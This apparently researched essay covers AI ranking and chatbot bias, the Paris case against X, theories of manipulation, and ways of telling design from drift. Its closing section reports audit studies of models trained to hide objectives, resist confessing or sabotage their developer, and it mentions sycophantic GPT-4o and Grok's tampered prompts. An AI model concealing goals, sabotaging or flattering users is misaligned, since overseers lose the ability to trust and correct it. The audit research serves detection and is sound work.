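On 7 May 2026 the prosecutor's office announced that investigating judges would take over the case. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that Musk had failed to appear for questioning on 20 April. The prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. By then the case also covered sexual deepfakes made with Grok and suspected complicity in distributing child sexual abuse material. Musk had called the original investigation "politically motivated". Formal investigation is a stage of French criminal procedure,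 not a finding of guilt, and opening the judicial investigation did not establish that anyone had tampered with the algorithm.

French criminal law generally requires intention for an offence of this kind, so prosecutors would probably have to show that someone deliberately distorted how the system worked. A tilt that emerged from engagement would probably not be enough. Prosecutors might not have to show that users' opinions changed. It is also unclear how the offence applies to the system's owner, because a hacker who alters a ranking plainly interferes with someone else's system, but an owner normally decides how the system should work.

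Investigating judges can seek internal messages and question employees, so the case could produce evidence unavailable to outside auditors. Without such evidence, the accusation of deliberate tampering remains unproven.

### Whether manipulation requires intention

Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intention. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Their definition explains why manipulation wrongs someone in a way that an accident does not, since a manipulator treats the other person's mind as a tool. The definition also keeps the term from covering every influence people fail to notice, such as the effect of the weather on their mood.

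The definition is harder to apply to a company that wants engagement and changes opinions in the process. Its managers may intend to exploit users' anger to get comments without intending to turn anyone against a carbon tax. They could then be manipulating people into commenting, but changing their opinions only as a side effect.

Marcia Baron has a less demanding account. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, a manipulator must have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it, but need not be aware of intending to manipulate. This fits managers who want comments, know that a ranking weight attracts them by spreading hostile posts, and keep the weight anyway. It also fits much of what happened at Facebook after its researchers described the effects of its ranking.

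Michael Klenk emphasizes carelessness. He argues that manipulators want to produce some effect on people but do not care whether their method gives those people good reasons for it, and that the influence does not have to be hidden. On this account, a ranking team that tries to increase comments and never asks how the feed produces them could be manipulative, even if it does not know that the feed has a political tilt.

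The accounts lead to different verdicts on the four histories of the carbon-tax weight. The table is based on the assumption that the feed works by provoking anger in a way users do not notice.

| How the weight came about | Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Baron | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner orders it to reduce support for the tax | Manipulation of opinion | Manipulation | Manipulation |
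| Managers see the tilt and launch anyway | Possibly manipulation into commenting, but not of opinion | Probably manipulation | Manipulation |
| The team never checks political posts | Probably not of opinion | Depends on what the team knew about its method | Probably manipulation |
| Tuning software finds it | Probably not | Probably not | Depends on how little the company cared about the method |

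Defining manipulation as requiring intention or awareness gives managers a reason not to investigate how their system works, because they become manipulators only once they know. Klenk's account removes that reason by treating the failure to ask as part of the fault. It also fits chatbots trained on user approval well, since a thumbs-up does not show whether the answer gave the user good reasons. OpenAI was not wholly careless in this sense, because it also rewarded GPT-4o for correct answers.

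The main objection to Klenk's account is that it covers too much. A shop that plays cheerful music wants people to stay and may not care whether the music gives them a reason to. Calling this manipulation puts it in the same category as a secret political campaign. A defender could reply that some manipulation is trivial, but then we learn little about how serious a case is from calling it manipulation. Of the three accounts, Klenk's probably best identifies what is wrong with ranking purely for engagement, while Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's better identifies the cases that deserve the most blame.

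### Whether a system's purpose is what it does

Some critics of technology companies would set aside the question of what anyone intended. They cite the British management theorist Stafford Beer, who said that "the purpose of a system is what it does". Beer thought it pointless to claim that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. On this view, if a feed reliably spreads hostile posts, spreading them is part of its purpose, whatever the company states as its mission.

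The saying is useful against excuses. Companies describe their aims favourably, and a result that continues for years gives us information that a press release does not. But if the saying is literally true, no system can fail at its purpose. The writer Scott Alexander objected in 2025 that a cancer hospital that cures two thirds of its patients does not have the purpose of curing only two thirds. The saying would also imply that praising Hitler was a purpose of Grok in July 2025, although xAI apologised and took the chatbot offline.

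A weaker version avoids this problem. If the people in control know what a system does, can easily change it and leave it alone for years, their inaction is evidence that they accept the result, though not proof that they want it. Facebook's managers kept using downstream MSI because they valued engagement, and would presumably have been happy to get the same engagement without the divisive posts. An equally profitable alternative may persuade a company to drop a tilt it merely accepts, but it will not persuade an owner who wants the tilt.

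### Consequences for blame and repair

Blame depends heavily on what people knew and wanted. An owner who secretly steers voters deserves more blame than a team that failed to run a test, even if both produce the same two-point change. The AI Act reflects this in how it sets fines. Article 5(1)(a) does not require intention, but the criteria for fines include whether an infringement was intentional or negligent. A regulator can therefore stop a harmful practice without proving intention, and consider evidence of it when setting the fine.

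A company can start to fix a biased AI feature before anyone decides who is to blame. If X's explanations favour one side on abortion, X can rewrite the guideline that causes most of the bias without finding out what its author intended. Under the DSA, a regulator could press for such a change by showing that the feature poses a serious risk. Waiting for proof of intention would leave the bias in place, possibly for years.

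Intention also matters when a regulator decides how far to trust a company after a bias in its system has been corrected. Managers who never wanted the bias have little reason to restore it, and may help look for similar problems. An owner who wanted it could comply with an order to remove one instruction, then get the same result through a ranking weight or a change in training. Regulators would then need continuing access to the system, because checking that the instruction was gone would not reveal the new source of bias.

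A conviction in Paris could punish deliberate tampering without giving users a balanced feed, because removing anything Musk added might leave the older tilt in place. An acquittal would not show that the feed was balanced, because the court would have considered only whether someone committed an offence.

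## What evidence separates design from drift

The Paris case depends on what people at X wanted, which measurements of the feed alone can't show. Arguments about AI and opinion often treat three questions as one: whether an effect exists, which component of the system causes it, and whether anyone in control wanted it. Answering one can leave the others open. Researchers know that Twitter's ranking favoured the right before 2022, but not which part of the ranking was responsible. In Grok's case, they have identified the sentence that tilts its explanations of posts about abortion, but they don't know what the sentence's author wanted.

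Researchers can show that an AI system affects opinion, and locate the cause, by changing the system and comparing the results. Evidence that anyone intended the effect usually has to come from records of what people knew, what alternatives they had and what they said when they chose, because researchers can't rerun a manager's decision with a different motive.

### Timing

Timing is most useful for ruling out causes. For example, a tilt that existed before Musk owned Twitter can't have originated with him.

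Timing alone is weak evidence that a particular change caused an effect, because companies often change several things at once and users react to the same news that prompts the changes. It helps to compare the effect with something the change should not have affected. Suppose views of an owner's posts double in the week after a software update. If views of other prominent accounts rise by 90% in the same week, most of the increase probably came from the news. If views of the other accounts stay flat, the update is a better explanation.

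A short delay between a change and its apparent effect also leaves less room for other causes. Grok began bringing up South African farmers within hours of a change to its prompt. Facebook's ranking change and the shift that some researchers saw in favour of Republicans were most of a year apart, and much else happened in between.

### Removing a component

Ablation is the best way to locate a cause. When Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the four guidelines behind Grok's "Explain this post", the one about mainstream narratives increased pro-life claims and reduced pro-choice and neutral ones. The guideline asking for context and backstory mainly added neutral claims. So the tilt did not come from giving Grok guidelines in general.

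Each result describes what a guideline does when the other three are present. Components can interact, so one whose removal changes nothing may still be part of the cause. Suppose two ranking rules are each enough to put attacks on the carbon tax at the top of a feed. Removing either one changes nothing because the other keeps the attacks there, so an engineer who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributes. Testing every combination solves this for two rules, but 20 rules have more than a million combinations.

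Outsiders also usually have to test a copy of a system. The result for "Explain this post" applies to the real feature only if X has made no unpublished additions to it.

### Comparing developers and stages of training

A secret decision at one company is a poor explanation for a bias shared by models from rival companies, but several companies could have deliberately adopted the same policy.

Differences between companies are just as easy to misread. Bladon and Bent broke down their results by the country in dispute with China. Qwen's preference for China was strongest against Japan (+4.39 in log-odds) and the United States (+4.34), and much weaker against Venezuela (+1.11) and Indonesia (+0.78). Baichuan's model favoured China only against Venezuela and Indonesia, while Yi showed a clear preference for China only against the United States. If one government order explained these preferences,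 they should be more alike across models, although companies can carry out the same order differently.

Some apparent differences of opinion come from differences in how models format an answer. The chat version of GLM almost always began with a new line, so it initially gave the letters A and B a combined probability of about 3 in 100 million. Yi often began with an opening bracket. Once Bladon and Bent corrected for this, they found that post-training had moved Yi away from China, not towards it as it had first seemed.

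Comparing a base model with its post-trained version shows at which stage a bias becomes measurable, but not whether anyone wanted it. Companies also disclose too little for outsiders to separate the steps of post-training. Bladon and Bent suggest testing copies of a model saved after each step, as OLMo's developers publish such copies. Some base models barely answer the questions. Mistral's put only 0.04% of its probability on the answer options A and B combined, so its answers reveal very little.

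### Effects too specific for engagement to explain

Optimizing for engagement can explain why angry posts spread, but it doesn't explain well why one account's views jumped in a single week when viewers were no more likely to like its posts. It also can't explain why a chatbot asked about baseball would discuss South Africa. Such effects suggest that somebody singled out the account or the subject.

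This inference is safer for rules that people write by hand than for behaviour that software learns. Training can link a behaviour to a name without anyone asking for it, which may be why Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions.

### Documents, testimony and later conduct

Internal documents can record an aim directly, but they can also mislead. A memo shows what its author knew but not whether an executive read it. Leakers and journalists choose what to release, and people who expect disclosure may avoid writing things down. Sometimes the relevant record was never made. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who points out that companies personalising advertising produce so many versions of their ads that they may be unable to monitor them all or recover them later.

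Testimony is more credible when it embarrasses the speaker, as OpenAI's admission about its testers did. xAI's claim that somebody changed Grok's prompt without permission protects the company, and no outsider has confirmed it. A statement of aims made before a change, such as Musk's promise about Grok's answer on Western civilisation, is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards.

Outside investigators can check such accounts, but the company may set the terms. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the only external investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information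 from their report. A platform could impose similar terms on an inquiry into how its feed affects political opinion.

A company shows whether it accepts an effect by how it responds after discovering it, as Facebook did when it was slow to stop counting angry reactions. A quick correction is weaker evidence of innocence after a scandal, because even a company that wanted the effect would then have reason to remove it. Investigators should also check again later, because a company can restore what it removed, as xAI reportedly did with one of Grok's prompts.

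### The cases side by side

The table separates effects on posts and answers from effects on people's opinions. "Unknown" means that no published evidence settles the point.

| Case | Effect shown | Cause located | Intention documented | Effect kept after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's 2018 ranking change | Yes, on the reach of divisive posts; on opinion unknown | Partly: reaction weights and downstream MSI | Yes for engagement; none for political effects | Yes, in part, until at least 2020 |
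| Rightward tilt of the Twitter and X feed | Yes, on posts and on opinion | Ranking as a whole; component unknown | Unknown | Unknown: a tilt remained in 2023, but its cause may have changed |
| Reach of Musk's posts, February 2023 | Yes, on reach; on opinion unknown | Probably a software change | Disputed: Platformer alleges it, Musk denies it | Unknown |
| Simulated recommenders | Yes, on simulated users | Yes: the reward and the training method | None, except where Sparr rewarded extreme clicks | Does not apply |
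| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes, on answers; on opinion unknown | Partly: OpenAI blames a combination of changes | None | No, though milder sycophancy remains |
| Left lean of most language models | Yes, on answers; on opinion unknown | Partly: training text and post-training | None | Yes in most models, though some developers train against it |
| Chinese models' refusals | Yes, on answers; on opinion unknown | Probably the companies' training or filters | Yes, in published rules | Yes |
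| Qwen's preference for China | Yes, on forced choices; on opinion unknown | Post-training; component unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tilt in AI-edited posts | Yes, on posts; on opinion unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| "Explain this post" | Yes, on explanations of abortion posts; on opinion unknown | Yes: one guideline | Unknown | Unknown |
| Grok on "white genocide", May 2025 | Yes, on answers; on opinion unknown | Yes, according to xAI: a changed prompt | Implied for the unnamed author; xAI denies approving it | No |
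| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Yes, on answers; on opinion unknown | Probably the prompt; exact wording disputed | Yes for defying the mainstream press; none for antisemitism | Partly: a related prompt reportedly returned |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views | Yes, on answers; on opinion unknown | Unknown; xAI offers an explanation | None | No, according to xAI |

Researchers identified causes most reliably when they could run the system themselves and change one part of it. The clearest evidence of intent comes from a government that published its rules and an owner who said publicly what he wanted. The strongest evidence of an effect on opinion concerns the X feed, but it is not known which component caused the effect or what anyone's motive was.

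### How much each piece of evidence should count

Bayes' rule is a way to combine evidence. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is false.

In a hypothetical case, an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that the owner of a social network deliberately tilted its feed towards his own party, and an 80% chance that the tilt came from drift. The odds of intent are therefore 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25.

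The investigator first finds a general tilt towards that party. The chance of finding one is 0.9 if the owner wanted it. Under drift it is still 0.6, because engagement often produces tilts by itself. The ratio of 1.5 raises the odds of design to 0.375, a probability of about 27%.

The investigator then finds a rule in the code that boosts the owner's account by name. The chance of such a rule is 0.5 under intent and 0.01 under drift. This ratio of 50 raises the odds of intent to 18.75 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

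An owner who wanted to help his party would be more likely to produce a general tilt than to write such a rule, but the rule is far stronger evidence of design because drift would hardly ever produce it. Learning of the rule can also bring people with different suspicions closer together. If one person initially thought design was 5% likely and another thought it was 50% likely, learning of the tilt would raise their estimates to about 7% and 60%, while learning of the rule would raise them to about 80% and 99%.

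Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the owner intended the tilt, so under drift the chance of finding the rule must be 0.01 whether or not the feed tilts. This could be false. An owner might boost his own account out of vanity, and if he posts mostly about politics, the boost might tilt the feed without his intending it. Feeds that tilt by accident would then contain such a rule more often than other feeds. If the chance of finding the rule in them were 0.05 instead of 0.01, the final probability would be 79%.

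People make the same mistake when they count one fact twice. If two teams measure the same tilt, the second study makes the tilt more certain but adds almost no new evidence about the owner. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 again would wrongly raise the probability from 27% to 36%.

The calculation also depends on the assumption that the rule exists. Suppose the investigator has only a press report, which would appear 90% of the time if the rule existed and 5% of the time if it did not. The probability of intent then rises to about 75%, not 95%. These numbers are all guesses, and investigators would argue about them, but writing them down shows which guess the conclusion depends on.

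### When someone chooses a neutral objective for its political result

Design is hardest to distinguish from drift when an owner chooses an ordinary objective, such as maximizing comments, because he knows it will help his party. The code and the feed would be the same if he had cared only about comments. Every measurement of them is therefore equally probable under both motives, and even more precise experiments should not change the investigator's opinion.

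Records of the alternatives might. Suppose analysts tested three objectives:

- Ranking by comments keeps people on the network for 30 minutes a day and produces no tilt.
- Ranking by watch time keeps them for 31 minutes and moves the feed one point towards the owner's party.
- Ranking by reshares keeps them for 28 minutes and moves it four points.

Profit is enough to explain the owner's choice if he picks watch time. If he picks reshares, he gives up three minutes of watch time a day for every user, and investigators can ask why. He may have a good reason, such as attracting new users. But investigators can ask only if somebody kept the results. At X, such records would include any saved comparisons that used the code's labels for Democrats and Republicans.

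A series of decisions is more informative than one. Suppose an owner chooses ten times between two settings that perform equally well for the business, and nine times picks the one that helps his party. If politics played no part, at least nine of the ten choices would favor his party only about 1% of the time. This inference holds only if the settings really are equal and investigators see all the choices. A leaker who passed on only the suspicious choices could create the same pattern.

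A change in circumstances can also help distinguish the two motives. An objective that helps the owner's party this year may help its opponents after an election, if their posts start to attract more comments. An owner who wanted comments would keep the objective, while one who wanted political influence would have a reason to replace it. But outsiders can't count on such a reversal. If the owner read one test result, told nobody why he made his choice and never had to change it, there may be no evidence of his motive.

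### Audits of models with a planted objective

Researchers can test their methods by planting an objective in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Goyal and colleagues point out that the successful teams had access to the model's training data and internal parameters, while the team that failed was limited to an API. Because only one team failed, its skill or luck could also have played a part.

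AI agents later played the same game. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity succeeded 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the data and inspecting the model's internals were both key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on a new game.

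In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours across 56 models, including opposition to AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An examination counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

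With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside its role as an assistant. In one group of models, the investigator found the opposition to AI regulation in 15 of 16 attempts with this tool and in one of 16 without it. Tools for inspecting the models' internals helped less. On the models that best resisted confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

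These results seem to conflict with those of Marks's team, where success was associated with access to the model's internals. But the most successful tool in *AuditBench* still needs access that a normal chat window does not provide. The value of internal access also depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained software to perform three simulated audits. More queries and computing power helped more than internal access in measuring how differently a system treats two groups, but internal access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had reported a false response to a query. These two simulations used small classifiers, not chatbots or feeds. If the results hold for political audits, outsiders could measure a political tilt by asking enough questions, but would need to see inside the system to check whether the company was showing them its real behaviour.

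Another approach compares a trained model with a reference version. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that magnifies the differences between the two models' word probabilities, which brings out words the trained model would normally be very unlikely to produce. Outsiders rarely have an earlier version of a commercial model to use as the reference.

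An audit also has to avoid false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide. Two harmless models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since an auditor who wrongly accused half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

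Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small part of a model, while an emergent behaviour may be spread more widely through it. Auditors who practise only on planted behaviours could therefore miss drift.

Finding a model's hidden objective would still not show who, if anyone, intended it. In these tests, everyone knew that researchers had planted something. A preference for Russia in a commercial chatbot could have come from the company, a single employee or propaganda that the company had unknowingly collected. The training data might narrow this down. For some of their models, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents describing each behaviour, and a company would struggle to explain such a collection as an accident. If an auditor found only ordinary web pages,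 they would next ask who chose them and what that person knew.
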